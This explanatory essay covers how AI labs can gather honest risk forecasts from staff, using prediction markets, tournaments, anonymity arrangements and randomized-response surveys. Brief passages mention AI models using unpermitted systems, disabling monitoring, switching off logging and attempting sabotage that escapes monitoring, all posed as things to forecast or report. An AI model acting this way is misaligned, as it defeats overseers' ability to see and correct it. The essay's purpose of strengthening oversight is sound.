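| Koch Industries | 2008–2013 | 1,345 | 57 | 220 | Recognition for the best traders |

Google let all employees trade in its markets, which focused on quarterly goals such as finishing a project on time. Slightly less than half of the questions were about these goals, and a third were just for fun. Ford invited staff from relevant departments to forecast weekly car sales and the popularity of possible new features. Koch, which makes chemicals and other basic materials, picked 58 people to forecast outside events such as commodity prices and elections, and all but one took part.

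The markets did well against experts. Ford's market forecast weekly sales with about 25% less squared error than the company's official forecaster, although there was so little data that the difference could be chance (p = 0.104). Google's market beat experts by a similar margin on demand for its products, and Koch's beat them by 8% to 9% on economic figures. The Google and Koch experts had only chosen the ranges or cut-off points for the market's questions, so they may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

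Google's traders were too optimistic about the company, especially about whether projects would finish on time. After adjusting for other pricing errors, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that contracts on timely completion were overpriced by about 24 percentage points. They found no clear optimism about product quality or demand. Optimistic traders were often recent hires or friends of the project's team members. Team members seemed optimistic too, but they made too few trades to confirm it.

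Some of this may have been an attempt to impress managers, but mood mattered too. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices for outcomes good for the company went up three or four points and soon fell back. Employees trying to mislead their managers would have had no reason to follow the stock market so closely.

Across all of Google's company-related questions, the optimism fell from about 21 points at the start of the period to zero by the end. Experienced and successful traders bet against it and made money, while people who did badly tended to stop trading. Koch's traders, who forecast events they couldn't control, showed almost no optimism from the beginning. Ford's market on new features performed badly, overrating features that had only lukewarm support among staff. Ford changed the market's format after about two weeks, too soon to show whether traders would have learned.

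An AI lab should therefore expect its staff to be too optimistic at first about their own deadlines, including safety deadlines. If staff say there is an 80% chance that a new monitoring system will be ready before a launch, the lab shouldn't rely on that estimate until it has seen how several such forecasts turned out.

### Why the markets closed

Google's first prediction market closed for legal and staffing reasons, not because it was inaccurate. Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), explains that its founders wanted to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law prevented this. Google lobbied for an exemption until 2010, by which time the financial crisis had made deregulation unpopular. Without a public launch, the team couldn't get engineers, its members moved on, and the last contracts paid out in 2011. Cowgill later wrote that they should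 have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

Schwarz started a second market at Google in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 people had used it, but he struggled to get managers to act on its forecasts. Managers who planned data centres mostly accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate, but they had other priorities, such as transparency and control over who got scarce computing power. At Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent, an executive told Schwarz that a similar market would help divisions share safety figures, and that this was the opposite of what his division wanted.

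In 2022 Google ran a contest on its prediction market about large language models, with questions mostly about Google's own models and products. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, executives wanted to know what OpenAI and Microsoft would do next, which nobody had asked the traders to forecast. A lab that wants its executives to use a tournament should find out which decisions they face before writing the questions.

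Companies may also restrict internal markets because the forecasts reveal too much. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies whose senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle. Google avoided the questions most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue, partly because the answers could have become inside information. A lab about to sell shares would have the same problem with a market on whether its next model will be safe enough to release.

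Anthropic has an internal prediction market too. According to Schwarz, an employee announced it at a 2024 conference and said it had a "focus on decision-makers". The company doesn't appear to have published any results, and no frontier lab appears to have described an internal forecasting tournament about danger. The closest public evidence comes from outside the labs.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

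From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Some were experts on these threats, and the others were "superforecasters", people who had forecast accurately over periods of up to about two years. Participants explained their estimates to one another. To reward answers that nobody can check yet, the institute paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive arguments and those who correctly predicted what other participants would say.

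According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of discussion changed few minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits the explanation, but the forecasts could also be what they sincerely believed, since someone can reasonably think that AI will be safe for three years and very dangerous in thirty.

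By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and participants had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

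The full results don't show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and they were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

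The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. A modest link would be hard to detect with only 38 questions and mostly skilled participants. Still, labs have no evidence that accuracy on short-term questions shows who is right about catastrophe.

A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tried to find short-term questions that would settle the argument. It brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, whose estimates of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

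### How a tournament can go wrong

A forecast can change the event it describes. Google had missed its goal of hiring a certain senior executive for six quarters in a row, and traders had bet heavily on those misses. A manager joked to the whole company about "the lack of brown-nosing", changed the plan, and filled the post that quarter. This was good for Google, but anyone who had bet on a seventh miss would have lost money, partly because the manager had acted on the earlier warnings.

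At a lab, this can leave a forecaster with no accurate answer to give. Suppose the company will repair a model if she puts the chance of a serious incident at 20% or more, and repairs would cut that chance from 40% to 5%. If she reports 40%, the company makes the repairs and the chance falls to 5%. If she reports 5%, the company does nothing and the chance stays at 40%. Her best expected Brier score, 0.07, comes from reporting exactly 20%, which she doesn't believe in either case. Reporting 40% would earn a worse 0.17, so the tournament penalises her for reporting the risk the company faces if it does nothing.

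The company can avoid this by asking for two estimates, one with repairs and one without. She can then answer 5% and 40% honestly. But if the company makes the repairs, it will never learn whether 40% was right, and she may have exaggerated it to make sure the repairs happened. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasting systems access to labs' code and research notes, and triggering regulation based on their estimates of how likely deploying a model is to cause disaster. Whenever such a trigger stopped a deployment, nobody would find out whether the forecast had been correct.

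Forecasts conditional on different futures have the same drawback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. At most one of these estimates can be tested, because progress can't be both slow and rapid, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether such a small probability was accurate.

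Ford partly avoided this problem by showing every feature to focus groups whatever its traders predicted, so every forecast could be checked against a result. A lab can similarly ask for forecasts about tests it will run anyway. When little is at stake, it can also decide at random. For example, if it has 40 similar internal tools, it could add a new monitoring system to 20 of them at random and ask staff to forecast the number of incidents in each half.

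Prizes can encourage people to exaggerate. Suppose 50 people all believe an event has a 10% chance, and the most accurate forecaster wins the whole prize. If they all report 10%, each has a 1 in 50 chance of winning. If one of them reports 0% instead, that person wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the time. Once several people report 0%, someone else may do better by reporting 100%. Google avoided this by converting winnings into raffle tickets, so that a slightly better result brought a slightly better chance of a prize.

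Tetlock and Mellers warn that people who answer for outcomes may stay close to the consensus for fear of standing out, reasoning that their employer can't fire everyone. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that people at Google who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly similar trades. Neighbours may have shared useful information, but either way a lab can't count ten forecasts from people who sit together as ten independent opinions. A market makes copying easy because everyone can see the price, so sealed estimates are safer.

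Some staff can also bring about the outcome they forecast. Someone who has bet that a project will finish on time may work harder, which is harmless. But a researcher who has forecast no security incidents has a reason not to report one, and a tester who has forecast that a model will fail has a reason to keep testing until it does. Even small prizes could encourage this if a person's reputation depends on the score.

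### A tournament on nearer questions

A lab could run a tournament every three months with about 20 questions. Most should be about events with a 5% to 60% chance of happening, because scoring is not very informative for rarer events. The examples below cover incidents, test results and outsiders' findings.

| Question for the next three months | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Will staff log at least three cases of a model using systems it had no permission to use? | An outside auditor with access to the logs |
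| Will any internal model score above 50% on a named sabotage test? | The test team |
| Will the company declare that a model has crossed a named capability threshold? | The published decision |
| Will outside testers get a released model to disable its monitoring? | The testers |
| Will an outside reviewer disagree in writing with the company's latest risk rating? | The reviewer |

Tournament questions should cover both test results and official decisions. If staff forecast a 60% chance that a model will pass the test for a dangerous ability but only a 10% chance that the company will declare the threshold crossed, the board should ask them why.

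The rules could be as follows:

1. Everyone answers every question. Otherwise people can improve their average by choosing the easy ones.
2. Nobody sees another person's forecast until the deadline.
3. People who can cause, prevent or settle an outcome may forecast it, but they earn nothing for that question.
4. The company uses the logarithmic score and accepts no answer below 0.1% or above 99.9%, which keeps every score above −7.
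5. For each question, a forecaster gets 100 × (7 + score) raffle tickets, and each ticket has the same fixed chance of winning. Someone who said 30% gets about 580 tickets if the event happens and 664 if it doesn't.
6. A second raffle of equal value rewards the written reasons that colleagues rate as most useful.
7. Forecasters see their own scores, and their managers don't.

The questions need precise wording. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who had forecast an early restriction would get no credit for this near miss. The outside auditor could test each question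 beforehand by inventing three near misses and checking that two colleagues agree on how to settle them.

The answer scale also affects estimates, particularly of small probabilities. A commenter on the announcement of the 2022 tournament pointed out that members of the public put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that they expected it to be weaker among experts. A forecasting form could show both formats, so that anyone who enters 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000".

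The tournament shouldn't take much time. Commenters on the same announcement noted that about half of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, and one participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast. Twenty questions at five minutes each would take less than two hours a quarter.

### What a good score says about catastrophe

After two rounds, the lab would have results for 40 questions. Suppose staff gave every event a 15% chance, although they believed the true chance was 30%, and they were right. Based on their forecasts, the lab would expect six events, but about 12 would happen. If the events were independent and 15% had been correct, 12 or more would happen only about 1% of the time. The lab could therefore be fairly confident that the forecasts were too low, but it could not tell whether staff had deliberately lowered them or were honestly too optimistic.

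A good score shows that someone follows the evidence, handles probabilities well and will report bad news that events are about to reveal anyway. They will probably also do well on similar questions. Google's successful traders, for instance, tended to keep making money. But the same person might shade an estimate of catastrophe, because nothing will expose the distortion. The 2022 tournament also gives no reason to think that good short-term forecasters are better judges of long-run risk, so a lab shouldn't give their catastrophe estimates much extra weight.

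The scores are more useful for checking parts of an estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model will attempt sabotage this year, a 10% chance that an attempt would escape the company's monitoring, and a 1% chance that an undetected attempt would lead to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.03% risk of catastrophe. Within a year the lab can learn something about the first figure from incidents, and about the second by staging attempts and counting how many the monitoring misses. No tournament will show whether the third figure is right, and if it should be 10%, the risk is ten times as high. The lab can only ask the researcher to explain that figure to informed people who might disagree.

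## Deciding how anonymous the answers should be

Somebody has to know who gave which estimate if a company wants to score forecasts or ask follow-up questions. But staff who disagree with the official view may be honest only if nobody can trace their answers to them. A company can use different arrangements for different questions, and it has options besides fully named and fully anonymous answers.

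### Four levels

| Level | Who can link an answer to a person | What the company can do besides counting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Colleagues, and perhaps the public | Ask follow-up questions, give experts more weight, keep track records |
| Known to a manager | The manager, who promises not to tell | The same, through the manager |
| Known only to an outside party | Someone with no say over careers, such as a university | The same, through the outside party |
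| Unlinkable | Nobody | Very little |

Answers are anonymous in the strict sense only if nobody can link them to the people who gave them. If a manager or an outside party can make that link, the answers are confidential, meaning that someone could reveal who said what but has promised not to. A company that calls a confidential survey anonymous may lose its staff's trust the first time a manager mentions someone's answer.

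The company can run a simple unlinkable survey by printing 60 single-use codes and letting each person draw one from a bowl. The codes stop anyone from answering twice, and nobody records who drew which.

### How small groups give people away

A company can remove every name from a survey and still reveal who said what. Suppose that 18 people answer, as many as Anthropic surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, and that the company breaks the results down by team and seniority (the figures are invented):

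| Team | Junior respondents | Senior respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | 5 | 3 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 |

If the company publishes an average for each cell, the figure for senior infrastructure staff is one person's answer, and colleagues can probably guess whose. Each of the two senior safety researchers can also work out the other's answer from the average and their own.

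Leaving a cell blank doesn't hide an answer if the company publishes enough of the others. If the four infrastructure staff average 8% and the three juniors among them average 4%, the four answers add up to 32 and the juniors' to 12, so the senior person said 20%. Updated results can reveal an answer in the same way. If 18 people average 5%, and the average rises to 6% when one more person replies, that person said 19 × 6 − 18 × 5, or 24%.

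Every extra question about the respondents makes them easier to identify. Five teams, three levels of seniority and two offices give 30 combinations, so 60 respondents would average only two in each. Larger groups aren't protected either if all their members give the same answer. If all eight research engineers tick "likely", anyone who sees the group's results knows what each of them ticked.

Any minimum group size is somewhat arbitrary. Five is reasonable for a published average, because four people would have to pool their answers to work out the fifth. Ten is safer for results that go to a team's own manager, who knows the people well and may be able to guess. A company could use these rules:

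1. Choose the groups before the survey, and ask only for the personal details needed to form them.
2. Merge any group of fewer than five with another one.
3. Subtract each published group from every larger group that contains it, and check that at least five people remain.
4. If everyone in a group gave the same answer, publish only a combined result for several groups.
5. Show the full spread of answers for the whole sample, but not for each group.
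6. Don't update the results until at least five late replies have arrived.

In the example, the company would have to combine the infrastructure team's answers with another team's, so it could no longer see whether the infrastructure team was unusually worried. If it needs to know that, it should invite more infrastructure staff.

### Login records, comments and writing style

An online form can identify people without asking who they are. If staff open it through the company's login page, the company may have a record of who did so and when. Sending reminders only to people who haven't replied requires a record of who has, so it is safer to remind everyone. Exact submission times can also identify people when there are few respondents, since an answer sent at 3 a.m. probably came from whoever was working then.

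AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, advises frontier lab employees who take its survey to use a personal device and a private network. It makes every question optional and stores any contact details separately from the answers. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. Both statements could be true if the first is about network addresses and the second is about how people move through the form. But a nervous employee can't tell whether that's the case, so a survey should list exactly what it records.

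Free-text comments are harder to protect. A report that a model twice switched off a logging tool is useful evidence, but the company can probably look up whose session it was. Writing style could also identify the author, since a lab has years of its employees' messages and could use a language model to compare an unsigned comment with them. Staff could ask a model to rewrite their comments first, but the company may log the request if they use its own model.

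It is safer for an outside party to paraphrase comments and let the people who wrote them check the paraphrases. Incident reports can go to the company separately from the risk estimates, so that investigators who trace a session to its user don't also learn that person's estimate of the overall risk.

### Honesty and effort

Coffman, Coffman and Ericson tested whether privacy and anonymity are enough to get truthful answers about sexuality. They randomly assigned 2,516 Americans either to a private, anonymous computer survey or to a version that also hid each person's answers from the researchers. In the second version, 65% more people reported a non-heterosexual identity, and 67% more said they disapproved of having an openly gay manager. Many people were evidently unwilling to admit either with ordinary anonymity alone.

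Lab staff have their own reasons to overstate or understate risk, so an anonymous survey might narrow the gap between what they believe and what they report without closing it.

Anonymity may also make people careless. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also increased "satisficing", or settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of thinking it through. Lelkes and colleagues argue that people who can't be linked to their answers have less reason to distort them but also less reason to take care. In Tetlock and Kim's 1987 experiment, people who thought their predictions were anonymous also did worse than those who knew beforehand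 that they would have to justify them.

The results of these experiments may not fully apply to AI labs. Carelessness could do more harm in a risk survey, because estimating a risk takes more thought than reporting one's sexual orientation. But staff who worry about AI have better reasons to concentrate than students filling in a questionnaire.

The better choice also depends on how many people answer. Careless errors in different directions tend to cancel out in an average, but shading in one direction doesn't. Let *g* be the average reporting gap, *s* the typical size (standard deviation) of individual careless errors, and *n* the number of respondents. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the group's average, compared with what its members would report if they were honest and careful, is

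*g*² + *s*²/*n*

Suppose that people who sign their answers shade them by four percentage points and make careless errors of six points, while anonymous people shade by one point and make errors of 12:

| Respondents | Expected squared error, named | Expected squared error, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 37 |
| 16 | 18.25 | 10 |
| 60 | 16.6 | 3.4 |

With these invented figures, anonymity is better for groups of eight or more. A company that wants the average view of 60 staff should lean towards anonymity, and one that wants a careful judgment from four specialists should lean towards named answers. This assumes that careless people err in both directions, because a larger sample won't help if they all tick the first option on the form.

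### What staff do when they can choose

Lab employees could sign recent open letters either by name or anonymously. One of these letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government in July to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list saved on the letter's first day, 28 July, has 1,134 people, of whom 867 signed by name and 267 (24%) anonymously. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Several leaders signed by name, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

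About a quarter of the first signatories wanted to support the statement without being publicly identified. We don't know whether they were avoiding a manager or someone else, such as journalists, relatives or strangers on the internet. The list shows an anonymous signatory's employer, which reveals little about someone at Google but would reveal a lot about someone at a ten-person start-up.

The signatures are a poor guide to what staff believe about risk, because nobody had to give a probability. The statement mentions "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and someone who puts that risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,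 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

Some signatories gave reasons that had little to do with the size of the risk. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, wanted to keep the option of changing pace. He has also put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but readers could not have inferred that estimate from his signature.

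Signing by name was also unusually safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some employees may even have felt they should sign because their bosses had.

It is even harder to tell what the people who didn't sign think. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These rates don't reliably measure how worried each lab's staff are, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed and its employees may have been more likely to hear about the statement from colleagues. The other 90% of Anthropic's staff may include people who were away, people who think the danger is small, and people who want a complete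 halt.

People may also sign only if enough others do. A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggests surveying lab employees on whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge to stop work. Such a survey would help in organising a stoppage, but it too would measure employees' willingness to act rather than their estimates of the risk.

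An earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came from people with more to lose. Current and former employees of frontier labs published it in June 2024. It asked companies for an anonymous way to report concerns internally, among other things, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI. Longterm Wiki lists 13 signatories. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise it, which AIWI reports put at risk about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's net worth. The 2024 letter criticised the companies, whereas two of those companies endorsed the 2026 statement, so the growth from 13 signatories to more than 1,300 doesn't measure how much more worried or how much braver staff have become.

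### Checking employment without keeping names

An anonymous signature is worth little if anyone could have added it. For *We Will Not Be Divided*, another 2026 letter from AI company staff, the organisers dealt with this by verifying where people worked and then deleting their identities. Signatories had to trust the organisers briefly, but after the deletion there was no list to leak.

A survey's organiser could check each person's employment, remove duplicates and then destroy the link between names and answers, including copies in backups and email. After that, nobody could correct a mistake or ask a respondent what they had meant.

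IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project, notes in a design for secret petitions that lists of signatories have later been used as evidence against the people on them. Under its proposal, each signer's device overwrites the secret data behind a signature once the period for disputing it has ended, so anyone who seizes the device after that can't reconstruct what its owner signed. A staff survey probably doesn't need cryptography, but it should have a date for destroying its list of names.

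### Anonymous surveys of lab staff

There is very little public evidence on what lab staff say about danger when they are anonymous. No one appears to have published an anonymous survey that asks a random sample of them for the probability of a catastrophe. METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 was about how they used AI tools. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but most AI researchers don't work at frontier labs, so the results can't show what staff there think.

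The closest substitute is a set of interviews with 25 researchers, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and people from the labs were less sceptical than academics about explosive growth.

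The sample could easily be unrepresentative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found seven of them through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who have published on self-improving AI, or whom colleagues recommend for having thought hard about it, may be more worried than the typical engineer. The seven current lab employees in the sample can't tell us much about the thousands of others.

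The interviewers knew who the participants were, so the study was confidential rather than anonymous. They replaced names with pseudonyms, described employers only in general terms and let participants review their quotes. The list of participants describes all seven current lab employees simply as research scientists at a frontier AI company, which protects them well. Other descriptions, such as "Startup Founder", fit only one participant. A stranger couldn't identify the person from that, since there are thousands of founders, but somebody who had recommended a founder for the study might.

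AIWI's survey is closer to what a board or regulator would want. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. To keep out impostors, the organisers control where they recruit, include questions that only insiders could easily answer, and look for contradictory answers. These checks could catch an outsider who is guessing, but they might miss a former employee who knows the company well.

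The questions cover how staff raise concerns, what stops them and how companies respond. The answers could show whether people feel able to report a danger, but not how large they think it is. AIWI plans to publish a report, though no results appear to be available yet. It has published summaries of 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, involving safety risks and leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These show that some insiders had concerns serious enough to report outside the company, but they can't show how common such concerns are, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

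Some surveys publish answers only from people who consent, which can distort the results even when many people respond. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents put a risk at 20% and the other 60 put it at 5%, for an average of 11%. If half of the more worried group and 90% of the others agree to publication, the published average is about 9%. If those rates are reversed, it is about 13%. It is better to get everyone's consent to publish totals before they begin the survey, and to ask separately about quotes. A company that can't do this should at least state how many answers it left out.

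### Pseudonyms held by an outside custodian

Unlinkable answers protect dissenters best, but they limit what a company can learn. If someone answers 40% on an unlinkable form, nobody can find out whether they saw something alarming or misread the question. The company can't give more weight to an answer from someone who has used the model for 200 hours unless the form asks about experience, which makes people easier to identify. It also can't check whether the same person's earlier forecasts were any good.

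An outside custodian can recover much of this by holding the list that links people to pseudonyms. It could work as follows:

1. The company gives the custodian a list of eligible staff. The custodian contacts them through personal addresses and gives each a pseudonym.
2. Staff answer on the custodian's website. The company never receives individual forms.
3. The company sends follow-up questions to the custodian, who puts them to a random sample of people with high and low estimates and paraphrases the replies.
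4. The company decides in advance how to weight experience and past accuracy. The custodian applies the weights and returns only group results.
5. The custodian destroys the list on a date that everyone knows from the start.

Suppose four heavy users of a model put a risk at 20% and 12 other people put it at 4%. The plain average is 8%. If the company has decided to count heavy users twice, the custodian reports an average of (8 × 20 + 12 × 4)/20, or 10.4%. The company should publish both figures, because otherwise it could choose whichever weights gave the answer it preferred.

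Pseudonyms can also build up a reputation. An OpenAI employee known online as roon signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his real name, but said the organisers had decided to list him as roon, the name people knew him by. Readers could connect the signature with years of his posts. That kind of connection is useful to a public figure but could expose a respondent who needs to stay anonymous. If "Respondent 14" keeps writing about data centres and stops replying the week a data centre engineer resigns, readers could guess who it was. The custodian should therefore keep the permanent pseudonyms private and use new ones each round in anything it sends to the company.

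Companies already trust outsiders with secrets, as Anthropic did when it gave METR non-public material for its review of the February 2026 risk report. But a survey custodian has to keep secrets from the company that hired it, which is harder if the company can threaten to hire someone else. A fixed contract of several years would help, as would a clause barring the company from ever asking for the list. No frontier lab appears to have published a staff survey that works this way.

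Splitting the records between two organisations is safer than keeping them all in one. A university could hold the names and pseudonyms while an evaluation organisation holds the pseudonyms and answers. Neither could link a name to an answer alone, so a leak from one of them would do less damage. A court order to both could still reveal who gave which answer, and a promise of confidentiality does not replace legal protection from retaliation. Follow-up questions would also take longer, because the evaluator would have to send each one through the university.

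The date for destroying the list is also a compromise, because early deletion protects people better but track records take time to build up. With 20 forecasting questions a quarter, each person has 80 results after a year, which is enough to identify the worst forecasters. The custodian could then delete everything except the scores of people who agree to stay on for another year.

Staff may still not trust the custodian, and they are unlikely to admit this on a form that the custodian can trace. Once a year, the company can have staff draw codes from a bowl and use them to answer one question that can't be linked to them: "Was the last risk estimate you gave higher than, lower than or the same as what you believed?" If 15 of 60 people answer "lower", the company should treat the custodian's figures as too low, though it won't know by how much.

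## Survey techniques that protect or reward truthful answers

A confidential survey protects staff only if they trust whoever holds the list of names. Some survey techniques need less trust, because an answer reveals little even to someone who knows who gave it. Others pay people in a way that makes honesty the best strategy, even when no later event will show who was right. Most of these techniques need far more respondents than the 16 or 18 in Anthropic's published surveys.

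### Hiding answers behind a coin toss

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to A with a known probability, such as 75%, and otherwise to B. At a lab, A could stand for people who put a risk above 10%, and B for everyone else. Each person spins out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the pointer landed on their own group. Someone in A will say yes 75% of the time and someone in B 25%, so the interviewer can't be sure which group a yes came from.

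Later versions are easier to follow. Bogomolny's *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* describes one in which each person privately tosses two coins. If the first lands heads, they answer the question truthfully. If it lands tails, they ignore the question and say yes if the second coin landed heads or no if it landed tails. On average, half of the group answers truthfully, a quarter says yes regardless and a quarter says no regardless. Worried people again say yes 75% of the time and others 25%, so the coins give the same protection as Warner's spinner.

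Suppose a company asks 200 staff whether they put a certain risk above 10%, and 35% say yes. The true share follows from the way the coins work:

share saying yes = ½ × true share + ¼

true share = 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20

An estimated 20% of staff put the risk above 10%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2 × √(0.35 × 0.65/200), or about 7 percentage points. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been about 3 points.

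In return, staff get protection that doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. If a manager obtained the answers, someone who said yes would have a 43% chance (0.20 × 0.75/0.35) of really holding the view, and someone who said no would have an 8% chance. But a yes still makes a person look more worried than average, and repeating the question weakens the protection. Each yes triples the odds, so four in a row would raise the probability from 20% to 95%. A company that asks the same question every quarter should make sure nobody can link a person's answers across rounds.

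The technique fails in small groups. Suppose 20% of staff are worried and everyone obeys the coins. With 18 staff, the standard error is about 22 points. If every worried person lied in a direct survey, it would report 0% and be wrong by 20 points, slightly less than the typical error with coins. Under the same assumptions, the table shows how many of the worried staff would have to deny their view in a direct survey before the coins gave a smaller expected squared error.

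| Staff | Standard error with coins | Worried staff who would have to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22 points | Coins never do better |
| 50 | 13 points | 65% |
| 200 | 7 points | 31% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 14% |

A company could make the estimate more precise by changing the coin rule to require a truthful answer more often, but each answer would then reveal more about the respondent. In Warner's example of 1,000 people, 60% belong to the sensitive group, and a tenth of that group would lie if asked directly. The expected squared error is 60% smaller than with a direct question if a spinner points to the sensitive group 70% of the time, but 62% larger if it does so 60% of the time.

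Fifty years after Warner proposed randomized response, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of it. No frontier lab appears to have published a survey that uses it.

### When people don't follow the coins

In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had suggested that it would pass. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared the results in 19 counties with survey answers from 2,655 people who had voted there. About 65% of voters in those counties had voted no, but only 30% of respondents said they had when asked directly, and almost 20% didn't know or refused to answer.

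The researchers also gave 943 of the same people a coin version of the question, in which they said yes if their coin landed heads or if they had voted yes. Only someone who tossed tails and had voted no would say no. Of those who answered, 31.6% said no, and doubling this gives 63%, very close to the official result.

But some of them had clearly not followed the instructions. In a practice round, the interviewers asked whether they had voted at all. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have said yes however the coin landed, but about 8% said no. When the interviewers asked how the practice coin had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads. Even among college-educated respondents, the figure was 61%, so a lab shouldn't assume that all its staff will toss the coin properly. If the surplus over 50% came from people who said heads without tossing, the corrected estimate of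 the no vote is 55%, which is ten points too low but still much closer than the estimate from the direct question.

Mistakes like these can push an estimate in either direction. In the earlier example, 20% of the 200 staff are worried. If a fifth of all the staff ignore the coins and say no to be safe, 28% say yes and the formula gives 6%. If the same fifth tick yes or no at random, 38% say yes and the formula gives 26%. Both errors could occur in the same survey and cancel out, so an accurate total doesn't prove that individuals told the truth.

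Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, compared people's survey answers with what they had actually done. They recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games for a $2 bonus. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats, but they could estimate how many players cheated because an honest player wins one time in six. In another game, players won by rolling a six, and the computer recorded the roll, so the researchers could tell who had cheated.

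The researchers then asked players whether they had reported their result honestly, and none of the techniques worked better than a direct question. One was the version in which chance dictates some answers. Another was the "crosswise model", which asks people two yes-or-no questions, one sensitive and one harmless, and has them say only whether their two answers are the same. The crosswise model missed fewer cheats than a direct question but counted more honest players as cheats.

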